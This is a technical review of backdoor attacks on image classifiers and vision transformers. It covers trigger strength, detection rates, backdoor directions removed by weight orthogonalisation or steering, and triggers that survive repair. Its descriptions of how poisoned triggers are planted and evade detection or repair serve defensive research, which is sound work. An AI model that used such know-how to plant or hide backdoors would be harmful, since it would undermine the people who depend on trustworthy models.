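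Khaddaj and colleagues build their own defence on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, let g(k) be the average margin of a sample's label over the next-highest score, for samples that contain a feature, when exactly k such samples are in the training set. The strength is the gain from one more sample,

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

For a working backdoor, g is low with no poisoned samples and high with all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. The backdoor is therefore strong for some number of poisoned samples. If a natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a more effective trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defence should then flag the backdoor trigger instead of that feature.

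To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, each on a random part of the data, and fitted a linear model of how every training sample affects the margin of every other. They then searched for groups of samples that raise one another's margins the most. In seven of eight setups on CIFAR-10, a random poisoned sample had a higher estimated strength than a random clean one at least 97 per cent of the time. In the eighth, the figure was 61 per cent. The trigger looked weak there because each network trained on a random half of the data, which contained about 1,250 poisoned samples, and had already learned the trigger so completely that one more sample made no difference. When the networks trained on 30 per cent of the data, with about 750 poisoned samples, the figure rose to 99 per cent.

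The researchers computed those figures from the true list of poisoned samples to check the assumption. The actual search had no such list, and its scores ranked a poisoned sample above a clean one 74 to 96 per cent of the time. Removing the highest-scoring samples and retraining still worked as a defence. The retrained networks correctly classified 83 to 85 per cent of triggered images, compared with 11 to 76 per cent before, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In one setup, the method restored accuracy on triggered images to 85 per cent, while spectral signatures reached only 31 per cent.

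However, strength describes how training samples affect predictions, not which directions in feature space the trigger uses. A trigger could be the strongest feature in the data and still share all its directions with natural features.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved that, for a class of networks, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no test of the finished network's weights can reliably detect. The proof applies to networks with a fixed random first layer, later layers that can't distort distances too much, and bounded whole-number inputs.

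### Are real triggers unusually strong or consistent?

In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested detection on weaker attacks. When they lowered the poison rate from 5 to 1 per cent, or made a blended trigger half as visible, the chance that a detector ranked a poisoned sample above a clean one fell from about 98 to about 70 per cent. This result tests a possible objection to Khaddaj and colleagues, that their argument is right in principle but matters little in practice because the triggers people actually plant are much stronger than natural features.

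They also measured the trigger's effect inside the network, as the average change in the two neurons that respond to it most. Across several attacks, detectors and poison rates, this effect had a correlation of 0.71 with detection performance and accounted for about half of its variation. Triggers therefore vary a great deal in strength, and defences that need a strong trigger fail when the trigger is weak.

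The same study found that part of the lost signal can be recovered by training on the same poisoned data with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after a small, worst-case change to them. This training increased the trigger's effect on the neurons that already responded to it most. With some rescaling of the features, existing detectors then found 34 percentage points more of the poisoned samples on average. Yang and colleagues compared one detector with and without this training, and the gains were 2, 31 and 24 points on the three datasets. How far poisoned samples separate therefore depends on both the attack and how the defender trains the network.

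Strength alone doesn't identify a planted trigger, because natural features can also be strong. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean ImageNet network in which a small patch showing the eyes and beak of a junco, a kind of bird, changed the predicted class of 78 per cent of hummingbird pictures. In one round of a US government competition on finding backdoored networks, up to 40 per cent of the 552 clean networks had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor in image and text models, and *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) traces similar ones in models of program code to accidental correlations in clean data.

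Liu and colleagues test whether a suspected trigger consists of features that already distinguish two classes. They find the smallest set of neurons whose activations can be swapped between the classes to swap the labels, then find a second set in the same way for images of one class with and without the trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, they conclude that the trigger does consist of such features and call it natural. Adding this test to an existing scanner removed 78 to 100 per cent of the false alarms, but the share of planted triggers that the scanner missed rose by 0 to 30 per cent.

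These results support the claim that planted triggers mostly use features other than those that separate the classes, though in some tests a sizeable minority were exceptions. If "natural" features are the ones that separate the classes, the tennis ball would count as natural and the hat as planted, because hats don't normally distinguish cats from anything else. That doesn't refute Khaddaj and colleagues, since the method requires trusted clean images of every class and its own definition of "natural". A hat is still a natural feature in the ordinary sense, and a network may represent the planted hats along the same directions as any other hat.

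These attacks weaken the backdoor signal more than they reduce its consistency across samples. Yang and colleagues found a shared direction even in attacks with faint or varied triggers. Some trace also survived an attack intended to make the features of triggered and clean images indistinguishable. The detector in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* was correct on none of ten networks with that backdoor, but on 40 per cent of them once it suppressed the target class's own features.

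### Which of the four claims fail

The claim that triggered inputs shift consistently whatever the image shows is false for all-to-all attacks at the last feature layer, where the part of the shift that changes the label has to differ between classes. The claim about removal is doubtful at the same layer, since deleting the average direction can leave the class-specific parts in place. Neither problem extends to earlier layers, where FLARE's results suggest that images from all classes share a response to the trigger. For attacks with one target class, the shift was mostly just harder to measure.

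It is unclear whether the shifts lie in few directions. Yang and colleagues recognised nearly every poisoned sample using a single direction, but most of a sample's shift could still lie in other directions. An all-to-all attack needs only a few directions, and these could be the same ones that distinguish the classes. Liu and colleagues' comparison makes complete overlap unlikely for most planted triggers, but it covers only the features that separate two classes at a time.

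## A single backdoor direction in vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier than the convolutional networks in the earlier cases, depend on a backdoor direction. For each network, they computed a backdoor direction, added it to clean images, subtracted it from triggered ones, and edited the weights so that the network could no longer produce activations along it.

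### The running vector

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. The networks in this study use the standard ViT-B/16 design, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens, each with 768 numbers. The network adds a summary token, which starts without any image content and collects information from the other tokens over 12 layers. The output layer then computes the class scores from the summary token alone.

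Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so each token has a running vector that builds up over the layers:

vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output.

All layers write to the residual stream in the same coordinates, so a researcher can remove a direction from the whole network by removing it from everything added to the stream.

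### Adding and deleting the direction

At each layer, Karayalçin and colleagues compute s, the average difference between the residual stream vectors of training images with and without the trigger. They compute one version of s from the summary (CLS) token alone and another from all 197 tokens, joined into one vector of about 151,000 numbers.

They steer in both directions. Adding s to clean images should send them to the target class, and subtracting it from triggered images should restore their true labels. For each network, they report both success rates at the layer where the sum of the two rises most from the previous layer.

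*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced weight orthogonalisation and showed that it has the same effect as deleting the direction from the running vector at every step while the model runs. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) applies it to backdoored language models. In the vision transformers, the edit changes the matrix that turns patches into tokens and the output matrix of every attention and MLP layer.

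An invented running vector with two numbers shows how the interventions differ. Horses lie along (0.8, −0.6) and ships lie the opposite way.

| Image | Without trigger | With trigger | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (4, −3) | (6, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Ship | (−4, 3) | (0, 7) | (4, 4) |

The average shift is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the backdoor direction r is (0.6, 0.8). Steering subtracts (3, 4) from the triggered horse and leaves (3, −3). Deleting the direction removes however much of it the vector contains. For the triggered horse this is 6 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 4.4, so the result is

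(6, 1) − 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.36, −2.52).

This vector points in exactly the same direction as the clean horse's vector but is 16 per cent shorter, because the horse's own shift was not exactly parallel to r.

The weight edit, W_new = W − r rᵀ W, removes the component along r from every output of W. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and W has the rows (2, 3) and (1, −1), then W_new has the rows (0.8, 2.4) and (−0.6, −1.8). For the input (1, 1), W gives (5, 0) and W_new gives (3.2, −2.4). Every output of W_new is a multiple of (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to r.

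### Results for 33 networks

Karayalçin and colleagues downloaded 48 backdoored networks from *BackdoorBench*, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. The networks span poison rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent and three to seven attacks per dataset. Every attack relabelled its poisoned samples as one target class. The averages below cover the 33 networks in which the attack succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time.

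| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 12 | 13 | 8 | 33 |
| **Before any intervention** | | | | |
| Attack success | 97.6% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| Clean accuracy | 95.4% | 78.6% | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| **Clean images sent to the target class by adding s** | | | | |
| Summary token only | 59.3% | 62.1% | 89.0% | 67.6% |
| All tokens | 96.5% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 93.7% |
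| **Triggered images given their true label by subtracting s** | | | | |
| Summary token only | 22.8% | 19.7% | 21.6% | 21.3% |
| All tokens | 70.6% | 39.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| **After weight orthogonalisation** | | | | |
| Attack success | 0.3% | 15.9% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| Triggered images given their true label | 84.6% | 51.4% | 56.4% | 64.7% |
| Clean accuracy | 93.9% | 78.0% | 70.4% | 82.0% |

Steering all tokens activates the backdoor almost as reliably as the trigger, but deactivates it less reliably. Karayalçin and colleagues did not tune the steering strength or steer at several layers, which may explain part of the difference. Steering only the summary token works even less well, possibly because the other tokens still contain traces of the trigger and later layers can copy them back into it. The weight edit avoids this problem by removing the direction from every token at every layer.

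The edit reduced the success rate to below 5 per cent for every attack except the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, which still succeeded 54 per cent of the time at a poison rate of 5 per cent. That attack accounts for most of the remaining 6.7 per cent.

Even where the backdoor disappeared, the network labelled fewer triggered images correctly than clean ones. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the trigger distorting the image. Running the triggered images through a network without a backdoor would show how much the distortion matters, but they don't report this.

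### Does the direction contain more than the trigger?

A mean difference exists for any two groups of images, and steering along it can work even in a model without a backdoor. *No Training Wheels* (2025) steers vision transformers to correct their reliance on ordinary spurious cues, such as the background behind a bird. Karayalçin and colleagues don't find their result surprising, since earlier work had found linear directions for many other concepts.

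They also computed the direction with full knowledge of the trigger, so they do not present the edit as a defence. The result describes one trigger's effect, and Abad and colleagues found that convolutional networks repaired against a single trigger can remain vulnerable.

The average shift may include ordinary features of the target class, which would be a more serious problem for the idea of a separate subspace. The edit would then also make the network worse at recognising that class, but average clean accuracy would barely fall. On CIFAR-100 each class makes up 1 per cent of the test images, so a network that could no longer recognise the target class at all would lose at most one percentage point of accuracy.

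The study's appendix reports precision and recall before and after the edit without saying which class they describe. Recall is the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly. The values are multiples of 1 per cent on CIFAR-100 and of 2 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, as they would be for a single class with 100 or 50 test images, presumably the target class. These are the results for CIFAR-100 at a poison rate of 5 per cent:

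| Trigger | Attack success, before → after | Recall, before → after | Triggered images given their true label after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 79% → 0% | 91% → 70% | 81% |
| Blended | 99.5% → 54% | 92% → 81% | 23% |
| Image warp (WaNet) | 76% → 0% | 75% → 14% | 70% |
| SSBA (faint, different on each image) | 98% → 0.1% | 89% → 74% | 74% |
| BPP (fewer colour levels) | 98% → 0% | 73% → 38% | 64% |
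| TrojanNN (optimised patch) | 99.7% → 0% | 90% → 0% | 56% |

If this reading is right, the edit left the TrojanNN network unable to recognise the target class and the warp network nearly unable to, even though the warp network's overall clean accuracy fell only from 71.4 to 70.9 per cent. The averages over 33 networks exclude the patch and warp networks because their attacks succeeded less than 90 per cent of the time, but include the other four.

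One possible cause is the imbalance in the training data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a poison rate of 5 per cent adds 2,500 poisoned samples to the target class, so the network could learn to recognise that class mainly by the trigger. But the imbalance is greater on Tiny ImageNet at a poison rate of 10 per cent, where recall fell only from 92 to 88 per cent for TrojanNN and from 94 to 90 for SSBA, though it fell from 94 to 70 for the warp. The overlap with the target class varies widely, even for the same type of trigger.

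The recovered labels don't show that the direction is separate either. An edit that only stopped the network from predicting "dog" would also give a triggered horse image its true label, as long as its horse features were intact. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that subtracting s in late layers may do this, by preventing the network from ever predicting the target class. The recovered labels are better evidence that the trigger overrides natural features without erasing them.

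The study does not test random directions as a control. This omission is fairly minor for the weight edit, because a random direction in 768 dimensions contains on average about a thousandth of a vector's squared length, and deleting so little would probably leave the backdoor working. The control matters more for steering, since a large push in any direction can change a network's output. A more informative control for both would use the difference between the average dog image and the average image of other classes. If deleting that direction removed the backdoor equally well, the edit's success would be weak evidence for a direction specific to the trigger.

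### Where the trigger becomes one direction

Karayalçin and colleagues repeated the steering at every layer. For triggers that look the same on every image, such as patches and blended patterns, steering all tokens works from the earliest layers, before the network has combined the parts of the trigger. A blended picture of Hello Kitty, for example, puts an ear in one image patch and a bow in another, and each patch's token shifts differently. The all-token version of s can store a different shift for each position, so its success in early layers is not evidence that the trigger has become a single feature.

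Steering only the summary token gives a better indication. It has little effect in early layers, then activates the backdoor much more often within two or three layers. For SSBA this happens around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. The warp, SSBA and BPP triggers reach the summary token earlier than patches and blended patterns. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that each token can detect these faint, widespread changes by itself, whereas detecting a fixed pattern depends on its position. They found the same ordering for a patch and a warp in two other transformer designs.

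The researchers also used adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes that an optimiser chooses to change a network's prediction. They perturbed triggered images so that the network no longer chose the target class, then computed the cosine similarity between the resulting change in the summary token's vector and the backdoor direction. The table gives the average similarities for images that returned to their original class, on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 10 per cent.

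| Trigger | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.85 |
| TrojanNN | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.54 | −0.81 |
| Blended | 0.07 | −0.21 | −0.64 | −0.96 |
| Image warp | −0.30 | −0.73 | −0.83 | −0.78 |
| BPP | −0.25 | −0.56 | −0.87 | −0.90 |
| SSBA | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.88 | −0.95 |

A cosine near −1 means the perturbation moves the image almost directly against the backdoor direction. This is roughly true for every trigger by layer 10, but it happens at a much later layer for the patch than for the warp. The value of −0.57 for SSBA at layer 4 probably has little to do with the backdoor, since perturbing clean images gives −0.48 at the same layer.

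Earlier work found that changing a triggered image's label takes more optimisation steps than changing a clean image's label. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the extra steps to the need to reverse the backdoor feature. However, moving any image out of the target class must remove some of the evidence for that class, so negative cosines would also appear if the backdoor direction contained ordinary target-class features.

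Perturbing clean images helps separate these explanations. On CIFAR-100 at a poison rate of 5 per cent, some perturbed images entered the target class without the trigger. If the backdoor direction were simply the direction that moves images into that class, all of these images should have moved along it. At layer 11, their average cosine similarity to the backdoor direction was 0.87 for BPP and 0.73 for the warp, but only 0.27 for the patch. In the network backdoored with the patch, images can therefore enter the target class mostly along other directions, which is evidence that its backdoor direction is at least partly separate.

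The high values for BPP and the warp could mean that the optimiser found the planted shortcut, as Karayalçin and colleagues believe, or that the shortcut shares directions with the class. The second explanation would fit both the large losses in recall for these two triggers and the earlier finding that BPP images closely resembled the target class in convolutional networks. Warped images did not resemble the target class in those networks, however.

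A test based on weights alone also distinguishes the triggers. Each class has a row c of weights in the output layer. If a backdoor is a shortcut, early layers may write directly along the target class's row. The test therefore computes |cᵀW| for the matrices that write into the running vector in the first few layers, and counts the entries above a threshold. It flags the class with the highest count if

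(highest count − second-highest count) / spread of the other counts > 3.

The test needs no images and takes about a minute per network. It works well for the warp and BPP triggers, gives borderline results for SSBA, and fails for patch triggers. This ranking matches the order in which the triggers reach the summary token. The results also show that some backdoors write along the direction that the output layer reads for the target class, though clean dog images need not lie in that direction.

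### Correcting images while the network runs

In Ahlers and colleagues' tests with known triggers, steering at the best layer brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of 21 combinations of attack, network and dataset. They turned this steering into a defence called FIRE, which also covers convolutional networks. FIRE has to estimate the shift without knowing the trigger.

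It assumes that another program has already flagged the suspicious inputs, and that the system must still label them, as a car must when it reads a traffic sign with a sticker on it. The defender has about 100 clean images and can read and change the network's activations, but cannot retrain it. For each flagged image, FIRE does the following:

1. Make a copy with some blur and altered colours. This tends to damage a trigger more than it damages natural features.
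2. At the earliest of five positions in the network, update the average features of the flagged images and of their altered copies.
3. Estimate the shift as ½(flagged average − clean average) + ½(flagged average − altered average).
4. Subtract this estimate from the image's features and run the rest of the network.
5. If the label changes, return the new label. Otherwise, try the next position, and keep the original label if none of them changes it.

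The estimate is crude at first. With only one flagged image, the subtraction moves its features to the midpoint between the clean average and the features of its altered copy. As more flagged images arrive, their individual content averages out and the common shift remains. The next table compares the results with those for a known trigger, using PreActResNet-18 on German traffic signs.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Triggered images, known trigger and best position | First flagged image | Tenth flagged image |
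|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 96% | 96% | 77% | 87% |
| Blended | 97% | 96% | 35% | 62% |
| Image warp | 97% | 96% | 20% | 42% |
| FTrojan (faint change in image frequencies) | 98% | 98% | 79% | 76% |
| BPP | 97% | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Input-aware | 98% | 84% | 71% | 62% |

The warp is the clearest example of a usable direction that a defender can fail to find. Subtracting the true average shift gives 96 per cent accuracy, while subtracting FIRE's estimate gives 42 per cent after ten images. For the last three triggers in the table, accuracy was lower on the tenth image than on the first. For BPP and the input-aware trigger, even subtracting the true average shift leaves a gap of 12 to 13 points, so a single shift does not fully restore accuracy on these images.

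ZIP is an existing method that uses an image generator to clean the input. FIRE was more accurate than ZIP in 9 of the 21 combinations on the first flagged image and in all 21 by the tenth. FIRE took 12 to 26 milliseconds per image, compared with about 1.4 seconds or more for ZIP. A much simpler method, which shrinks the image and pads the edges, was more accurate than FIRE against FTrojan in two of the three setups.

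When a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images flagged by the program that checks inputs were actually clean, average accuracy on the tenth image fell only from 73 to 69 per cent. Ahlers and colleagues measured accuracy only on triggered images, so the figures don't measure how often FIRE mislabels clean images that were flagged by mistake.

They also tried a variant closer to weight orthogonalisation. It moves each image along the estimated direction to the clean average, rather than subtracting a fixed shift, which erases any natural differences between images along that direction. This improved accuracy for the patch, blended and FTrojan triggers but could reduce it for the input-aware and warp triggers. These mixed results would be expected if natural features use the direction in some networks but not in others, although a poor estimate of the direction could have the same effect.

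## Image classifiers that stay vulnerable after the known trigger is unlearned

Weight orthogonalisation removed a direction that Karayalçin and colleagues had computed from one known trigger. Abad and colleagues ask whether other patterns can still activate the backdoor after a network stops responding to the known trigger. A classifier compresses a vast number of possible images into a few hundred features, so very different pixel patterns can produce similar feature vectors. If the backdoor is a region of the feature space, and the planted trigger is only one of the patterns that map to it, then teaching the network to ignore that trigger leaves the region in place.

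They planted four triggers in two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. The triggers were a white 3-by-3-pixel patch, a blended Hello Kitty picture, an image warp and an input-aware trigger. They started with networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. They took the 512-entry feature vectors from just before the output layer.

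### Moving clean features along the backdoor direction

To check that the backdoor direction does what the trigger does, Abad and colleagues took 100 random CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor classified correctly. They left the images alone and moved their feature vectors to

φ(x) + α|s(x)|u,

where u is the backdoor direction, |s(x)| is the length of the image's own shift, and α is the fraction of that length. The average probability of the target class was about 7 per cent at α = 0, about 90 per cent at α = 0.6 and nearly 100 per cent at α = 1. It stayed there up to α = 1.5. Between 0.3 and 0.7 the images differed widely from one another.

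The output layer's weights explain the curve. Because the layer is linear, each step along u adds the same multiple of Wu to the scores. Abad and colleagues report that Wu has a large positive entry for the target class and small entries for the others, so the target score climbs in a straight line while the rest hardly move. The network then turns scores into probabilities with the softmax formula,

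probability of target = e^(target score) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes).

This probability stays low while another class is well ahead, rises steeply as the target class overtakes it, and then levels off. The probability for the horse in the first section's three-feature network follows the same curve. The horse's feature vector is (4, 1, 0), its shift has length 3.16, and u is (0, 0, 1).

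| α | Horse score | Ship score | Dog score | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 3.8 | 44% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 6.3 | 91% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 9.5 | 99.6% |

An image whose own class has a smaller lead switches earlier, which would account for the wide differences in the middle of the range.

Abad and colleagues compare the starting value of 7 per cent with the 10 per cent expected from random guessing among ten classes, but a trained network doesn't classify images at random. A random sample of 100 images would contain about ten from the target class unless someone removed them, and those alone could produce an average of 7 per cent.

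The test shows that a shift in the average direction is enough to produce the target label, at least for the patch. It is weaker evidence that the direction is special, because the trigger makes the classifier assign the target label to images of every class, so the average shift almost has to raise the target score. Moving horses towards the average dog would presumably give a similar curve, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. Abad and colleagues also suggest that images vary little along u, except for real images of the target class. That would fit the idea of an unused direction, but they give no measurement.

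### Where adversarial noise leads

Untargeted adversarial noise is a perturbation that only has to make the network choose a wrong class, no matter which. When such noise was applied to Abad and colleagues' backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the backdoor's target class was among the least chosen, and in the network with the warp backdoor only 1 per cent of the images ended up in it. If the backdoor region lay close to ordinary images, the noise should have reached it often. Their explanation is that the noise pushes each image across the nearest class boundary, and the backdoor region is rarely on the other side. A defender who finds that the noise doesn't favour any class therefore can't conclude that the network is clean.

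Earlier work found the opposite. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) report in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* that backdoored networks put more than 40 per cent of such images in the target class, while a clean network spread them evenly over the wrong classes. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports the same figure. The vision transformers of Karayalçin and colleagues gave intermediate results. On CIFAR-10, they were closer to the 40 per cent finding. On CIFAR-100, the BPP trigger drew the most images into the target class. The patch and the warp reached only about 5 per cent at higher poison rates, and some other classes attracted similar shares.

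Mu and colleagues' networks had a clean accuracy of 94 to 95 per cent on CIFAR-10, and their attacks succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time. Abad and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks reached about 79 per cent, and their warp trigger worked only 60 per cent of the time. Mu and colleagues also chose the noise size separately for each attack. So the distance to the backdoor region probably isn't a fixed property of backdoors, and Abad and colleagues' result may describe weakly trained ones.

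Mu and colleagues also measured the distance between the features of adversarial and triggered images in the last convolutional layer, first with adversarial noise computed for a clean network and then with noise computed for the backdoored one. The distance fell from 48 to 16 for the warp, from 124 to 75 for the blended trigger and from 40 to 29 for the input-aware trigger. They conclude that both kinds of image activate the same neurons. But the backdoored network gave many of the adversarial images the target label, as it did the triggered images, and images given the same label tend to have similar features anyway. Real images of the target class lie near both groups in their plot of the feature space.

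Their defence gives a little more support. It fine-tunes the network on adversarial images with the correct labels, then on clean images. This cut the success rates of five attacks on CIFAR-10 to between 0.5 and 1.4 per cent. Fine-tuning on clean images alone cut them to between 4 and 13 per cent, so the adversarial images account only for the further drop.

### What survives repair

Abad and colleagues define an "alternative trigger" as any pattern, other than the planted one, that makes the network give the target label. Theirs are small pixel changes that differ from image to image. Before any repair, these triggers worked on 92 to 100 per cent of CIFAR-10 images in the ResNet-18 networks. The researchers then tried two repair methods. Neural attention distillation, described earlier, retrains the network to imitate a clean teacher. BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons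 with noise chosen to do the most harm, on the theory that backdoor neurons respond to such noise by favouring the target class.

| Trigger | Planted trigger after BAN | Other patterns after BAN | Planted trigger after distillation | Other patterns after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Blended | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| Image warp | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Input-aware | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

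Patterns other than the known trigger still succeeded in 63 to 87 per cent of cases after these repairs, although most of the repairs look complete by the usual measure. A clean network also gives the target label to about 10 per cent of triggered CIFAR-10 images, evidently because the test set includes real images of that class.

A third repair, which requires knowing the trigger, fine-tuned the network on triggered images with their correct labels. This reduced the planted trigger's success rate to close to chance, except for the input-aware trigger, but other patterns often remained highly effective. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) concludes from studies of this kind that a low attack success rate doesn't imply robust removal of the backdoor.

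### A backdoor region, or just the target class?

Whether the surviving patterns use the backdoor depends on what the backdoor region is, and Abad and colleagues define it in two ways. They first describe it as a subset of the feature vectors that the network assigns to the target class:

R ⊆ { z : g(z) = target },

where g is the output layer. Later they define it as the whole set, with an equals sign. On the second definition a photograph of a real dog lies in the backdoor region, and so does every adversarial example that the network calls a dog. The first definition avoids this but gives no test for which vectors belong to the subset.

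The paper acknowledges that an image can reach the target class through the backdoor or through ordinary dog features. It responds that its patterns move the features along the backdoor direction, and more so than ordinary adversarial examples aimed at the same class. How much this helps depends on how different the backdoor direction is from the direction that raises the output layer's score for dog.

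*InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) measured this for four triggers on CIFAR-10, also with ResNet-18. The main direction of the shifts had a cosine of 0.93 to 0.97 with the target class's row of weights. Some overlap is inevitable, since the trigger has to raise the target score, but the cosine is only 0.71 in the first section's four-feature network, where dogs and the trigger have features of their own. At a cosine of 0.96, real dogs could avoid the trigger's direction only if almost all of their score came from the remaining 8 per cent of the row's squared length. If Abad and colleagues' networks are similar, moving along the backdoor direction is nearly the same as raising the target score, so it can't distinguish the two routes.

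Abad and colleagues tested clean networks with the planted trigger's pattern but not with the other patterns. They found success rates near chance and concluded that those networks had no backdoor region. Small perturbations often fool ordinary networks, so the obvious control is to apply perturbations of the same size to clean networks. Without that control, the 63 to 87 per cent shows that perturbations can still push a repaired network into the target class, but not that they do so through the backdoor. The size of the perturbations is also uncertain, because the main text gives a limit of 32 brightness levels out of 255 for each pixel and the appendix gives 8.

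Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) ran the control in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They altered the planted triggers by up to 5 per cent of the brightness range (about 13 levels) and compared clean networks with repaired ones. The ResNet in the table is PreActResNet-18.

| Network and images | Clean networks | Repaired networks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 85% | 94% |
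| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 71% |
| ResNet, German traffic signs | 53% | 67% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 69% | 85% |
| Average | 62% | 79% |

Repaired networks are more vulnerable in every row, so the repairs don't fully remove the backdoor's effects. But most of the attacks' success doesn't require a backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, having been backdoored adds only nine percentage points to the success rate that perturbations of the same size achieve on a clean network. The two studies used different patterns and sizes, so one can't simply subtract Zhu and colleagues' 85 per cent from Abad and colleagues' figures. But 85 per cent is high enough that ordinary adversarial vulnerability alone could explain those figures.

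Zhu and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the backdoor remains inside a repaired network. They picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compared their activations on triggered images between networks, using a similarity score S that is 1 for identical patterns. At each layer they computed

(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean),

where both scores are similarities to the backdoored network, and then averaged over the layers. If the repaired network scores 0.7 and the clean one 0.4, the result is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. This coefficient stayed high in many networks whose attack success rate had dropped almost to zero, and for most attacks it was strongly correlated with how often the altered triggers worked. The scale probably exaggerates what is left, however. A repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights, so it would resemble that network more than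 a clean one does even if the repair had removed the backdoor entirely.

A different measure is how easily a network relearns the backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, briefly retrained repaired networks on 1,000 images that included a few poisoned samples. In networks repaired by two of the strongest methods, this retraining raised the attack success rate by about 82 and 85 percentage points on average. Clean networks didn't pick up the backdoor from the same retraining, and neither did networks that had unlearned the true trigger from correctly labelled examples. On CIFAR-10, their average attack success rate stayed between 2 and 3 per cent.

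Given this result, the patterns that still work after Abad and colleagues' third repair may be ordinary adversarial examples, because unlearning with the true trigger seems to remove the link between that trigger and the target class about as thoroughly as possible. Min and colleagues found such examples when the first perturbations they computed for repaired networks also fooled clean networks. A later version raised attack success by 66 points on average in networks repaired by other methods but hardly affected clean ones, so those repairs had left something specific to the backdoor. Min and colleagues didn't test BAN or neural attention distillation.

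Some evidence also supports the narrower definition, in which the backdoor occupies only part of the target-class region. Yu scored each image by its distance from the average clean feature vector, scaled by how much clean images vary in each direction. At a threshold that flagged 10 per cent of clean images, the score flagged 93 per cent of triggered ones. Triggered images therefore share their main direction with the target class but are still unusual in some other respect. The score failed on two of eight network designs. In VGG16 it flagged triggered images no more often than clean ones, so the backdoor there may have no detectable region of its own.

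### How many directions are needed

An attacker can plant several triggers for the same target class. If each trigger had its own direction, a defender would need at least one direction per trigger, but if the triggers shared a region, a few directions might be enough. In *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines*, Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested four convolutional networks and two vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with two to eight triggers per network. The triggers included patches, a single pixel, a blended pattern, a warp and a wave pattern. Each trigger had its own poison rate of 1, 5 or 10 per cent, so eight triggers at 10 per cent each poisoned 80 per cent of the training set.

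Their filter works at the last convolutional layer, or the equivalent point in a transformer:

1. Average the activations of some clean images.
2. Subtract that average from the activations of a batch of triggered images.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, which lists directions in order of how much of these vectors' total squared length each accounts for.
4. Keep the top k directions as the columns of a matrix V.
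5. While the network runs, replace every activation vector h with h − 0.78 V Vᵀ h, which removes 78 per cent of its projection onto those directions.

To choose k, they used the participation ratio, (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, where σ² is the squared length that one direction accounts for. If four directions account for equal amounts and the rest for nothing, the ratio is 4. If two directions account for 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2. They settled on 18 directions for a ResNet-18 with four triggers, each at a poison rate of 5 per cent, and used the same number for all the other networks.

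| Directions filtered | Share of squared length | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 94.2% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 51% | 94.1% | 1.9% |
| 18 | 62% | 94.0% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 78% | 92.0% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 87% | 57.0% | 1.2% |

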